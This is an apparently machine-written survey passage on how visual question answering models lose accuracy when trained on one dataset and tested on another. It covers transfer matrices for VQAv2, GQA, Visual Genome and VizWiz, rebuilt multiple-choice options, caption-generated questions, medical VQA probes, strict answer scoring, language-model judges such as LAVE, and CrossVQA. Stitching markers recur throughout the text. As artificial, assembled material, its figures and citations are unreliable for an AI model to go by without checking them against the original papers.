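Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues filled in this matrix for VQAv2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz. They used ViLBERT and ALBEF, each as a classifier and as a generative model, with and without pretraining on captioned images. These eight versions and sixteen pairs of training and test datasets make 128 experiments. They tested on validation questions because the official test sets are private. Visual Genome has no official split, so they randomly assigned 60% of its data to training and 40% to validation, with no image in both parts.

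Their appendix gives exact scores for the generative version of ALBEF, pretrained on 14 million images:

| Trained on | Training images | Training questions | VQAv2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 82,783 | 443,757 | **72.09** | 50.10 | 39.20 | 19.81 |
| GQA | 72,140 | 943,000 | 50.33 | **64.24** | 22.79 | 12.50 |
| Visual Genome | 59,635 | 868,259 | 33.39 | 23.64 | **44.55** | 12.25 |
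| VizWiz | 20,523 | 20,523 | 34.44 | 22.80 | 9.13 | **47.14** |

In every column, the copy trained on that dataset scores highest. The smallest loss is 5.3 points, or about an eighth of the reference score, for the VQAv2-trained copy on Visual Genome. Agrawal and colleagues consider even that relatively large. Visual Genome's validation set has 577,063 questions, too many for the loss to be a sampling accident. But technical choices can matter about as much. Two implementations of the ViLBERT classifier, which differ mainly in their image features, score 66.8% and 61.5% on GQA after training on GQA, a difference of 5.3 points. The loss on Visual Genome also falls to 4.4 points when ALBEF ranks a list of candidate answers instead of generating its own.

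Agrawal and colleagues also report that the largest drops occur on VizWiz. This is true if drops are measured from the source score, which falls by 52 points for the copies trained on VQAv2 and GQA and by 32 for the one trained on Visual Genome. But the largest drop from the target-trained reference is on GQA, where the VizWiz-trained copy falls 41.4 points short. The average drop from the reference is also almost the same on VizWiz (32.3 points), GQA (32.1) and VQAv2 (32.7). VizWiz stands out because training on any of the other datasets transfers poorly to it. The best copy trained on another dataset reaches 42% of the reference score on VizWiz, compared with 70% on VQAv2, 78% on GQA and 88% on Visual Genome.

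VQAv2 was the best training set for all three other tests, in every version of both models. Agrawal and colleagues argue that size cannot be the whole reason, since Visual Genome has nearly twice as many training questions. VQAv2 does have more images, though, and ten answers per question. GQA has the most questions, but a program built them from a few hundred sentence patterns. Size probably does explain some of the weakness of the model trained on VizWiz, which has about one twentieth as many training questions as VQAv2. ViLBERT models also learned from VizWiz to reply "unanswerable" or "unsuitable", and they gave those replies to 65% of Visual Genome's questions, all of which have answers. If ALBEF did the same, that would help explain its 9% accuracy on Visual Genome.

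Among the datasets it wasn't trained on, each copy trained on something other than VQAv2 scores highest on VQAv2. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is because VQAv2 is the most diverse of the four. A simpler explanation is that points are easier to get on VQAv2. It gives partial credit, and more than a third of its questions have "yes" or "no" as the answer, so a model that guessed on those would score nearly 20 points.

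### Multiple-choice transfer

A model that chooses from answer options doesn't have to predict how a dataset's annotators word their answers. But the options create another problem, which Chao and colleagues found when they transferred models between VQA and Visual7W. Their simple model scored how likely an option was to be correct, using features from an image network, the average word vector of the question and the average word vector of the option. It lost 27.5 points when transferred from Visual7W to VQA without its yes/no questions. Two more elaborate models, which learn which parts of the image to focus on, lost 31.0 and 27.6.

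In Visual7W, people wrote all three of the original wrong options for each question. In VQA, people wrote about three of the seventeen, four were random, and ten came from a fixed set of frequent answers. Chao and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of both datasets in which the same automatic procedure supplied six wrong options per question. The last column below gives the transfer score as a share of the reference after subtracting chance, which is 14.3% on the rebuilt versions.

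| Transfer | Wrong options | Score | Target-trained reference | Drop | Share of reference above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA to Visual7W | Original | 53.4 | 65.7 | 12.3 | 70% |
| VQA to Visual7W | Rebuilt | 46.1 | 52.0 | 5.9 | 84% |
| Visual7W to VQA | Original | 28.1 | 55.6 | 27.5 | 45% |
| Visual7W to VQA | Rebuilt | 45.6 | 53.7 | 8.1 | 79% |

Both versions have the same images, questions and correct answers, yet the accuracy loss from Visual7W to VQA shrinks by 19 points. Most of the original loss therefore came from how the wrong options were made. For example, a model can learn that an answer that often appears among the options is probably wrong, which doesn't require understanding the pictures.

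Some of the remaining loss comes from question types that are rare in one dataset. VQA has few "when" questions once the yes/no questions are removed. On Visual7W's "when" questions, with the original answer options, the VQA-trained model scored 41.8% and the Visual7W-trained model scored 80.3%. That loss is three times the average for this transfer.

Chao and colleagues then extended the matrix to five datasets by adding Visual Genome, VQAv2 and COCO-QA, an older dataset whose questions a program generated from captions. All five use COCO photographs and six rebuilt wrong options per question. They again left out the yes/no questions from VQA and VQAv2.

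| Trained on | Training questions | Visual7W | VQA | Visual Genome | COCO-QA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual7W | 69,817 | **52.0** | 45.6 | 49.1 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| VQA | 153,047 | 46.1 | **53.7** | 44.8 | 59.0 | 50.7 |
| Visual Genome | 727,751 | 58.1 | 52.6 | **58.5** | 65.5 | 50.1 |
| COCO-QA | 78,736 | 30.1 | 35.1 | 29.1 | **75.8** | 33.3 |
| VQAv2 | 276,875 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 60.3 | **53.8** |

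In two cases, a model trained on a different dataset beats the model trained on the target dataset. The Visual Genome model beats the Visual7W model by 6.1 points on Visual7W, and the VQAv2 model beats the VQA model by 1.5 points on VQA. In both cases, the training set resembles the test set and is larger than the target dataset's own training set. Enough extra data can therefore more than make up for a small shift.

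Visual Genome is also the best training set in this matrix, except that the two versions of VQA do better on each other. The Visual Genome model falls 3.7 points short of the reference on VQAv2, whereas ALBEF trained on Visual Genome fell 38.7 points short. The two results come from different models, but the tests also differ. In this matrix, models choose from a list that includes the right answer, so they can't lose points for wording. VQAv2 also has no yes/no questions here, and neither does Visual Genome. VQAv2's advantage as a training set seems to depend on open-ended answers and on tests that include yes/no questions.

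The size of the gap also depends on how much data the reference model had. With full training sets, 18 of the 20 transfers in the table fall below the reference. When Chao and colleagues trained the reference models on one sixteenth of each dataset, the reference score on Visual7W fell from 52.0% to 39.7%, and only 9 of the 20 transfers were below the reference. VizWiz is small, so more training data of the same kind would probably raise ALBEF's reference score on it and widen the measured gap.

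### Questions generated from captions

In most cells of these matrices, the pictures and the questions change together. In *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions*, Changpinyo, Kukliansky and colleagues (2022) built training sets that come closer to separating them. Given a caption about two bears lying on ice, for example, their program picks out possible answers such as "two", "bears" and "on the ice". It adds "yes" and "no", and a language model writes a question to fit each answer. Another language model answers the question from the caption alone, and if its answer is too different, the program discards the question and its original answer. Captions rarely mention what is absent, so the program borrows "How many" questions from other captions to get questions with the answer "zero".

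Generating questions from COCO's captions produced 3.5 million training questions, about six times as many as VQAv2 has. Another 13.3 million came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images whose captions come from the image descriptions in the pages' code. Changpinyo and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged 87% of the sampled COCO questions and 66% of the sampled web questions valid. They then trained the same classifier on each dataset, using the same list of 5,971 possible answers each time.

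| Trained on | COCO-QA | VQAv2 | Generated from COCO | Generated from web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-QA | **70.3** | 11.7 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| VQAv2 | 35.9 | **68.8** | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Generated from COCO | 55.9 | 60.0 | **72.6** | 56.8 |
| Generated from web images | 42.1 | 56.5 | 65.6 | **76.4** |

VQAv2 and the questions generated from COCO use the same photographs, but the VQAv2-trained model falls 28.2 points short of the reference on the generated questions. The model trained on those questions falls 8.8 points short on VQAv2. The two generated datasets use the same question-writing program but different images and captions. The losses between them are 19.6 points from COCO to web images and 7.0 points from web images to COCO. Changing how the questions are made can therefore reduce accuracy as much as changing the images and captions, or more. Each generated test set has only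 500 hand-checked questions, which gives a margin of about ±4 points. That margin is too wide to tell whether the VQAv2-trained model is really less accurate on the web images (41.6%) than on COCO's (44.4%).

The 8.8 points that the COCO-generated model loses on VQAv2 are spread unevenly across question types. It scores 93.2% on yes/no questions, against 96.3% for the VQAv2-trained model, and 64.8% against 69.2% on color questions. The gap is much larger on "How many" questions, where it scores 29.4% against 49.3%. The web-trained model does even worse at counting, scoring 19.5%, which makes sense because the published web captions had their numbers removed.

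Changpinyo and colleagues conclude that human-written training data makes models brittle and that their generated data makes them more robust. But the matrix favors their data. Three of its four test sets were made from captions, two of them by the same program that wrote the training questions. They also removed generated questions whose answers were not on the shared list, which came from VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, so the training data was partly fitted to the benchmarks. The generated datasets are also much larger than the human-written ones. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same number of questions and test them on a human-written dataset that neither had trained on.

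Deriving questions from captions does not guarantee robustness. COCO-QA's questions also come from captions, but they cover few kinds of answers, all one word long. A model trained on them scored 11.7% on VQAv2. In Chao and colleagues' multiple-choice matrix, the model trained on COCO-QA also did worst on every test except its own, though its accuracy was still about twice chance.

### Medical image archives and newer models

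Newer generative models can answer questions in many formats before any fine-tuning, so transfer studies can also compare a model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Training on one dataset should at least improve accuracy on a similar one.

*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) reports scores that allow this comparison for three medical datasets. VQA-RAD has 315 radiology images from the MedPix archive, and SLAKE has 642 CT, MRI and X-ray images, according to *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026). PathVQA has pathology images from textbooks and the PEIR digital library (*LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, 2025). Training on one of these datasets and testing on another therefore changes the source of the images, and also the medical specialty if either dataset is PathVQA.

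Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each vision-language model's internal activations, without fine-tuning the model itself. They gave the model an image, a question and lettered options, and recorded its activations at the last token of the input. The classifier learned to predict the letter of the right answer from up to 1,000 such examples from one dataset, and they then tested it on all three datasets. The rows marked "none" give the score when the model writes its own answer.

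| Model | Classifier trained on | PathVQA | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | PathVQA | **82.2** | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| InternVL3-1B | SLAKE | 63.0 | **83.1** | 58.9 |
| InternVL3-1B | VQA-RAD | 61.4 | 75.2 | **72.6** |
| InternVL3-1B | none | 62.8 | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | PathVQA | **83.8** | 56.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | SLAKE | 58.6 | **84.1** | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VQA-RAD | 58.6 | 71.3 | **73.0** |
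| Qwen3-VL-2B | none | 56.8 | 77.8 | 64.6 |

Classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset are 6 to 27 points more accurate than the model's own answers. When the training and test datasets differ, the classifier is less accurate than the model's own answers in nine of the twelve transfers, and the gains in the other three are below two points. The fourth training set, OmniMedVQA, covers eight kinds of medical imaging, but classifiers trained on it are also less accurate than the models' own answers on all three tests.

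Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the relatively good transfer from VQA-RAD to SLAKE to their shared subject, radiology. This can explain only part of the result. For InternVL3-1B, a classifier trained on SLAKE scores only 1.5 points higher on VQA-RAD than one trained on PathVQA, a difference that means little with only 263 test questions. For LLaVA, an older model, a classifier trained on VQA-RAD scored 54.7% on SLAKE and one trained on PathVQA scored 53.5%. The answer format may matter too. PathVQA's questions appear to be all yes/no, since its yes/no and overall scores coincide, while the radiology sets also contain questions with four options. A classifier trained on data where C and D are never correct is unlikely to choose them.

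A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples learns from very little data, and full training can transfer better. *VisMem* (2025) compares several visual reasoning systems trained on two general datasets with fully trained versions of the same systems. On four other benchmarks, the restricted versions lost between 1.1% and 5.3%, much less than ALBEF lost, although the underlying models' pretraining may already have included similar material.

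The result also depends on how good the model was before fine-tuning. In *Visual-TableQA* (2025), fine-tuning on one dataset of questions about pictures of tables improved LLaVA-Next on other table datasets. The same fine-tuning lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much stronger model, by 1.2 to 9.4 points on all five tests. *MedHallTune* (2025) reports gains on most of five outside datasets after fine-tuning on medical data meant to reduce invented findings. Fine-tuning on a neighboring dataset can evidently help a model that has much to learn about the task, but a model that already does the task well may mainly learn patterns specific to that dataset.

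### Learning the benchmark or learning the task

Agrawal and colleagues conclude from their matrix that pretrained models largely learn the fine-tuning benchmark and not the task. They reason that a model with a general ability to answer questions about images should lose little accuracy when only the dataset changes. Human performance gives some support for this standard, since people reach 89% on GQA by majority vote without the training set of 943,000 questions that ALBEF needs to get from 50% to 64%.

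But the reference score also reflects familiarity with the benchmark. A model trained on GQA has learned how GQA questions are phrased, which answers are common and which of two acceptable words counts as correct. A model that understood images perfectly but had never seen GQA would lack this information. The 14-point gap between the two ALBEF copies therefore combines the benefit of this familiarity with that of any reasoning ability gained from training on GQA. Chao and colleagues' rebuilt answer options are the clearest evidence that familiarity can account for the larger part, at least in multiple-choice tests.

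The strong form of the conclusion is also hard to reconcile with how much of the score carries over between datasets. The copy trained on VQAv2 keeps 88% of the reference score on Visual Genome and 78% on GQA, so a model can learn most of what it needs for those datasets from a different one. Some of what it learns may be shortcuts rather than visual skill, because a habit such as answering "white" to color questions can work on both VQAv2 and Visual Genome.

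Testing a model without the image would show how accurate such guesses are. Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024), in *SURE-VQA*, recommend this test for medical VQA, along with two other baselines: always giving the most frequent training answer to a question, and using the model without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Med and LLaVA on parts of three medical datasets and tested them on the parts held back, for instance training on CT and MRI images and testing on X-rays. Models without the images did surprisingly well. Adding an image-free score to each cell of a transfer matrix would show how much of the retained accuracy depends on the image.

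The evidence supports the narrower claim that a substantial part of a benchmark score is specific to the benchmark, and that this part is larger when the training set is narrow, as with COCO-QA or VizWiz. The cause of the loss may not matter to someone choosing a model to answer blind people's questions, because a high VQAv2 score is a poor guide either way. It does matter to someone trying to fix the model, but the accuracy for one pair of training and test sets isn't enough to identify it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they measured the effect of differences in the answers and left differences in the images and questions to later work.

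## Checking the failures: answer vocabulary, question format and strict scoring

A model can lose accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset even when it interprets the image and the question correctly. The right answer may be missing from its list of possible answers, or the model may word a right answer in a way that the scoring program marks wrong. Agrawal and colleagues tested how far these two problems could explain the drops in their transfer matrix. They also examined a sample of wrong answers by hand to look for other causes.

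### Answers missing from the list

A classifier model can only choose from its list, so Agrawal and colleagues calculated the highest score that each list allows, assuming that the model always picks the best answer available:

| Test dataset | VQAv2's list | GQA's list | Visual Genome's list | VizWiz's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | **92.9** | 73.5 | 52.7 | 79.4 |
| GQA | 96.7 | **99.9** | 62.4 | 82.5 |
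| Visual Genome | 65.1 | 44.8 | **74.2** | 40.9 |
| VizWiz | 43.6 | 36.6 | 32.3 | **86.2** |

A perfect classifier limited to VQAv2's answer list would lose only 3.3 points on GQA, so missing answers can explain very little of a VQAv2-trained classifier's accuracy loss there. On Visual Genome, a perfect classifier could reach at most 65.1% with VQAv2's list, but even with Visual Genome's own list it could reach only 74.2%.

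The limit is most severe on VizWiz, where a model can score at most 43.6% with VQAv2's answer list, compared with 86.2% with VizWiz's own. The many "unanswerable" questions in VizWiz probably account for part of that difference. About 21% of VizWiz questions also require reading text in the photograph, and answers such as brand names and prices are often too specific to be common in VQAv2.

A longer answer list does not always cover more of the test answers. Visual Genome's list is the longest of the four, but it allows at most 52.7% accuracy on VQAv2, probably because Visual Genome has no yes/no questions. VizWiz's list comes from about 20,500 training questions and allows up to 79.4%.

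Every classifier scored at least 21.5 points below the highest score its answer list allows, so missing answers are not the only problem. But this does not show how much of the gap missing answers cause, because classifiers trained on the target dataset also score below their limits.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only questions whose answers were on the source dataset's list. They also rescored the target-trained reference model on these questions. A fair comparison requires this because the questions have common answers and are probably easier for the reference model too. Suppose a classifier scores 36% on a dataset, the reference model scores 45%, and the classifier's list covers 60% of the questions. The classifier is then right on 60% of the questions it could have answered. Comparing that with the reference model's 45% on the whole dataset would wrongly put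 the classifier ahead. If the reference model gets 68% of the covered questions right, the gap has shrunk only from 9 points to 8.

In the retest, accuracy rose in most cases, but a notable gap remained for both ViLBERT and ALBEF, even with the choice of shared answers that gave the smallest gap for each test dataset.

An answer can be on the list and still have been rare in training. For each answer, Agrawal and colleagues compared the drop in accuracy with how much more frequent the answer was in the target's training data than in the source's. On VQAv2, GQA and Visual Genome, the rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.57, so answers that were rarer in the source data relative to the target data tended to lose more accuracy. The correlations were about as high for generative ViLBERT as for the classifiers, so even a model that can write any answer evidently does worse on those that were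 rare in its training data.

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about a third of the variation in ranks. It also mixes the effect of rare answers with that of rare subjects, because a model that has rarely seen the answer "zebra" was probably also trained on few questions about pictures of zebras. On VizWiz, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.34, and four of the nine were not statistically significant, so something other than answer frequency probably matters more there. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the blurred and badly lit photographs are one reason.

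### Reading the failures by hand

Agrawal and colleagues looked for causes beyond vocabulary by considering only answers that occurred in both the training and test data. They took the 30 that contributed most to the drop in accuracy and examined 20 randomly sampled failures on these answers. "Yes", "no", "left", "right", colors and numbers came up repeatedly. The reported examples come from the ViLBERT classifier. The researchers describe three kinds of error besides strict scoring.

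Some failures were on questions that combine several conditions. The VQAv2-trained classifier was 24 points less accurate than the GQA-trained one on GQA questions with the answer "no". GQA includes questions like "Are there both bison and zebras in the image?", whereas a typical yes/no question in VQAv2 is "Is the TV turned on?" Another GQA question is whether the cheese is to the right or left of the empty plate, compared with a VQAv2 question about which hand a man is holding up. "Yes" was also among the answers with the largest drops in accuracy on GQA. This makes it more likely that the classifier had difficulty with the questions themselves, because a bias toward answering "yes" should have raised its accuracy on "yes" questions.

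Other errors look like guesses based on which answers were common in the training data. The VQAv2-trained model often answered "2" on Visual Genome when the right answer was "1". A model trained on Visual Genome answered "helmet" to a VQAv2 question about what a skateboarder was wearing to protect his head, although he was wearing no head protection. People who wrote questions for Visual Genome were describing what they saw, so they probably had little reason to ask about a missing helmet. Separate experiments that deliberately change the answer frequencies test this explanation more directly.

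Models can depend on how a question is phrased. In VQAv2's training data, questions with the answer "chair" are mostly about what someone is sitting on. In GQA, they mostly begin "What kind of furniture is". The VQAv2-trained classifier got 48% of the "chair" questions right on VQAv2 but only 38% on GQA. The model trained on Visual Genome had mostly seen pizza in questions such as "What food is this?" and "What is on the plate?" When given the VQAv2 question "What snack is this?" about a pizza, the model answered "pineapple". It answered "tomato sauce" to "What's in the bowl", perhaps because it had not learned to associate pizza with bowls.

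Some answers were not even the right type. The same model answered "woman" when asked whether the person cutting carrots was right-handed or left-handed, and "rolled up" when asked whether there were more blue or black shirts. These errors are hard to attribute to the images, because a person could tell from the question alone that the answers made no sense.

The "chair" example is less conclusive. The ten-point drop is between different questions about different photographs, and GQA's chairs may be harder to identify. GQA also has just one reference answer per question, so a model that answered "armchair" would score zero. A similar problem affects the results for the GQA-trained model, whose accuracy on the answers "dog" and "cat" was 47 and 43 points lower on Visual Genome than on GQA. GQA questions usually include the words "What animal", while Visual Genome has questions such as "Who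 is holding the Frisbee?" The word "animal" rules out most wrong answers, so the Visual Genome question would be harder even for a model familiar with its wording. Asking the same question about the same image in different words would avoid this problem.

The GQA-trained model failed on simple color questions in VQAv2 and Visual Genome, such as the color of a woman's pull luggage or the main color of a strawberry, and Agrawal and colleagues say it is not clear why. The model was also weak on color questions in GQA itself, so the change of dataset can't be the whole cause.

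Reading failures by hand can reveal a problem and suggest an experiment, but it can't show how much of the gap the problem causes. These failures came from the answers that contributed most to the drop, so common answers such as "yes" and "no" were likely to appear among them even if their accuracy fell only moderately. The failures also weren't compared with a matching sample of correct answers. Finding that half the failures involved compositional questions would mean little if half the correct answers did too. A stronger study would label a random sample of all questions by type, without knowing the models' answers, then compare the source-trained and target-trained models on each type.

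### Right answers scored as wrong

Exact matching rejects even small differences in wording. On Visual Genome, "helmet" scored zero because the reference answer was "helmets", and "table" scored zero because the reference was "on table". Such mismatches are more likely when a model is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. When asked "When was this photo taken?", the model trained on Visual Genome matched the reference answer, "daytime", while the model trained on VQAv2 answered "winter". Both answers are reasonable, but only the first model had learned how Visual Genome's annotators usually interpret the question.

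Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, sorted such cases by type. They took 400 answers that scored below 0.5 although at least four of five human judges had accepted them. These are the main categories, with shares that add up to more than 100% because some answers fall into several:

| Reason for the mismatch | Example question | Answers that differ | Share |
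|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | What are the sticks for? | "balance", "pushing" | 34% |
| More or less detail | Where is the hydrant? | "on the right", "right" | 28% |
| Synonyms | What is the setting of this picture? | "field", "plains" | 21% |
| Poor question or vague answer | How many sheep are there? | "many" | 18% |
| Human judges were wrong | – | – | 8% |
| Same stem or different formatting | What shape is the building? | "rectangular", "rectangle" | 6% |
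| General and specific terms | What is in the blender? | "vegetables", "carrots" | 5% |

Better text cleaning could fix the cases where the two answers share a stem and some of those where they differ in detail, but not the largest group, where the model gives a valid answer that the annotators did not think of.

Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect of strict scoring by asking people to judge ViLBERT's answers. They tested versions trained on VQAv2, GQA and Visual Genome on 10,000 random questions from each of these datasets, and on the 1,440 VizWiz test questions left after removing the unanswerable ones. They left out models trained on VizWiz because these too often answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable". Five crowd workers saw each image, question and answer, but not the reference answers, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. An answer counted as correct if at least four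 workers accepted it.

Human scoring raised accuracy by up to 33.5 points. On every test dataset, the increase was larger for the generative version of ViLBERT than for the classifier, as expected for a model that phrases its own answers. On most of the datasets, the increase was also larger for models trained on other datasets than for the reference model trained on the target dataset, so strict scoring had made the gap between them look bigger than it was.

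After human judges rescored the answers, generative ViLBERT still had six gaps of 2.2 to 20.6 points, averaging 10.8, according to Agrawal and colleagues' slides. With automatic scoring, generative ALBEF falls an average of 23.7 points below the target-trained reference over the six transfers between VQAv2, GQA and Visual Genome. The two averages can't be subtracted because they come from different models. But if ViLBERT's drops were similar before rescoring, human judging removed about half of the gap.

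Human scoring also has errors. It gave lower accuracy than the automatic program for models trained on GQA and tested on either GQA or VQAv2, and for models trained and tested on VQAv2. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reference answers. When asked whether a kite was flying high enough in one VQAv2 question, four of the ten annotators had said "yes", enough for a full score, but four of the five new judges rejected that answer.

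Such conflicts were rare, though. In each of those combinations, four or more judges rejected only 48 to 128 answers that had an automatic score of at least 0.9. Requiring four judges to agree may have lowered the scores more. The judges split three to two on 32% of the questions, and this rule counts all of those answers as wrong. A simple majority rule would have accepted some of them. If such splits are more common on unfamiliar datasets, a majority rule would also have reduced the remaining gap.

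### Language models as judges

Hiring five people to judge every answer is too slow and expensive for routine testing. A program that measures the similarity between two phrases is cheap, but similar phrases can have opposite meanings, as in "the man on the left" and "the man on the right". In Mañas and colleagues' tests, BERTScore, which compares word representations from a language model, had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with human judgments, compared with 0.60 for exact matching.

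Their alternative, LAVE, asks a language model to rate each answer. The steps are as follows:

1. The program removes reference answers that occur less than 25% as often as the most common one.
2. It gives the language model instructions, eight worked examples, the question, the remaining reference answers and the answer to judge. Yes/no questions have their own set of examples.
3. The language model writes a short explanation and a rating *r* of 1, 2 or 3.
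4. The program converts the rating into a score of (*r* − 1)/2, so an incomplete or ambiguous answer gets 0.5.

The judge has no access to the image. Mañas and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand and found that they needed the image to judge only 12, because the reference answers usually contained the relevant information. Adding a caption made little difference to the overall results.

The LAVE paper tested its metric against human judgments of about 22,000 answers. The table shows rank correlations with those judgments, using GPT-3.5, the best of three judges, for LAVE's ratings. BLIP-2 and PromptCap were not fine-tuned on the test dataset. BLIP, an older model, was fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on another, as in a transfer matrix.

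| Model | Test dataset | Exact matching | LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | VQAv2 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| BLIP-2 | Visual Genome | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| BLIP-2 | OK-VQA | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| PromptCap | VQAv2 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| PromptCap | OK-VQA | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| BLIP trained on Visual Genome | VQAv2 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BLIP trained on Visual Genome | OK-VQA | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| BLIP trained on VQAv2 | Visual Genome | 0.42 | 0.58 |
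| BLIP trained on VQAv2 | OK-VQA | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| All | All | 0.60 | 0.69 |

LAVE is clearly better for the two models without fine-tuning. For BLIP, it is better only on Visual Genome, where each question has one reference answer. The human judges also disagreed fairly often (Krippendorff's α was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), so no scoring method could have matched them very closely.

Mañas and colleagues attribute the results for BLIP to its larger number of wrong answers, which exact matching reliably rejects but a language model sometimes accepts. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" as an answer to "What does this device generally do?" LAVE was also weaker on yes/no questions, where its correlation with human judgments was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for exact matching. When LAVE used either of the two open judges, the correlation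 was only 0.78. In 38% of the yes/no questions, the reference answers included both "yes" and "no", which gave the judge contradictory evidence.

A lenient judge affects the gap differently from exact matching. If *p* is the true share of right answers, *m* the share of right answers that the scoring misses and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the reported accuracy is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

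Suppose the reference model answers 70% of questions correctly and a model trained on other data answers 50% correctly. If exact matching rejects 5% of the first model's correct answers and 25% of the second's, the scores are 66.5% and 37.5%, a gap of 29 points instead of 20. If a judge accepts every correct answer but also 10% of wrong ones, the scores are 73% and 55%, a gap of 18 points. The gap narrows because the less accurate model gives more wrong answers, so it gains more from the judge's errors.

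Changing the scoring method does not always change how models rank. On OK-VQA, LAVE and exact matching ranked the models in the same order, though the gap between BLIP-2 and PromptCap was smaller under LAVE. Mañas and colleagues recommend exact matching during development, because it is fast, and LAVE for final results.

By 2026, several vision-language benchmarks were using stronger judge models and checking their decisions against people's. *MemLens* (2026), which tests long-term memory in vision-language models, used the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL as its judge. The judge's decisions matched the human consensus 93.6% of the time. *MemLens* also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The κ of 0.86 implies that chance agreement was about 54%. Using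 a different judge did not change the ranking of the models.

Judge models agree less with people on finer distinctions. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), judge models scored lists of five answers by how far the answers agreed in meaning. They gave exactly the same score as human experts for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. For *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four people rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's decisions were on 250 answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.82 with its scores. Most of the disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or too much leniency, which were also problems for GPT-3.5 in 2023.

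A high correlation does not rule out leniency. If a judge gave every answer 0.2 more than a person would, the correlation would be perfect but every score would be too high. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first filter for judge models, then compares their κ with the human graders' κ. The human graders averaged 0.801, and the models that passed scored from 0.781 to 0.816.

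Some tests avoid free-form answers. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes MMStar, which is multiple-choice, and HallusionBench, which uses yes/no questions. These formats avoid the problem of matching words, but Chao and colleagues' experiments showed that answer options can themselves create a gap. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* also used a language model to infer the final answer from a vision-language model's written reasoning, without the image. The inferred answer matched the vision-language model's in 94.3% of cases, but matched the answer inferred by people who read the same reasoning in only 83.3%. The people may have been less careful, or the language model may have followed the reasoning too readily.

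*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists other known biases of judge models, including preferences for answers in a certain position, of a certain length or from the judge's own model family. Position bias matters mainly when a judge compares two answers, and family bias should largely cancel out between two copies of the same model, but length bias may not. *MemLens* found that its judge was more lenient toward answers of one to three words. A copy trained on VQAv2 has learned to give mostly one-word answers and a copy trained on Visual Genome longer ones, so the same judge could score their answers differently. A single figure for the judge's agreement with people would not reveal this. Anyone who uses a judge to measure a gap should check its errors separately on each copy's answers.

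## Experiments that change only the images or only the questions

VizWiz differs from VQAv2 in its photographs, questions and answers. An experiment can separate their effects by changing one and keeping the others fixed. For example, if a model answers the same questions about sharp and blurred copies of the same photographs, any difference in accuracy comes from the blur.

Let *s*(*v*, *q*) be a model's accuracy on familiar images *v* and familiar questions *q*, and let *v*′ and *q*′ be unfamiliar ones. The effect of changing only the images is *s*(*v*, *q*) − *s*(*v*′, *q*), and the effect of changing only the questions is *s*(*v*, *q*) − *s*(*v*, *q*′). These differences are hard to interpret unless the correct answer stays the same or changes in a known way. The new images or questions may also be harder for any model, and few of these experiments check for this by including a model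 trained on data like the new set.

### CrossVQA

Akula, Changpinyo and colleagues (2021), in *CrossVQA*, asked whether images or language cause the loss between VQAv2 and VizWiz. They needed VQAv2-style questions about VizWiz photographs and VizWiz-style questions about COCO photographs, so they trained a program to write them:

1. They pretrained a transformer on 12.4 million web images with captions, then trained it on VQAv2 and VizWiz together to produce a question and its answers from an image. Each example carried a label naming its dataset.
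2. To get a VQAv2-style question about a VizWiz photograph, they gave the program that photograph with the VQAv2 label. A separate network suggested likely opening words and answers.
3. Three crowd workers judged each of 3,000 generated samples. The researchers dropped a question if two workers found it irrelevant to the image. If the answer was wrong, the workers wrote a correct one.
4. Akula and colleagues tested three VQAv2-trained models on 2,100 of the relevant questions.

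For a photograph of a man in a tie, the program might ask about the tie's color in the style of VQAv2, or "Can you please tell me how many men are in the picture?" in the style of VizWiz. It also wrote questions for Open Images, a collection with more varied objects than COCO. The generated questions had word frequencies close to those of the dataset they imitated, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most 0.11, compared with 0.57 between real VQAv2 and VizWiz questions.

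| Images | Question style | Relevant questions | Correct generated answers | ViLBERT | LXMERT | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | VQAv2 | 97.8% | 69.8% | 62.5 | 60.1 | 58.1 |
| VQAv2 | VizWiz | 96.0% | 74.8% | 57.8 | 50.5 | 55.1 |
| VizWiz | VQAv2 | 69.8% | 52.1% | 26.6 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
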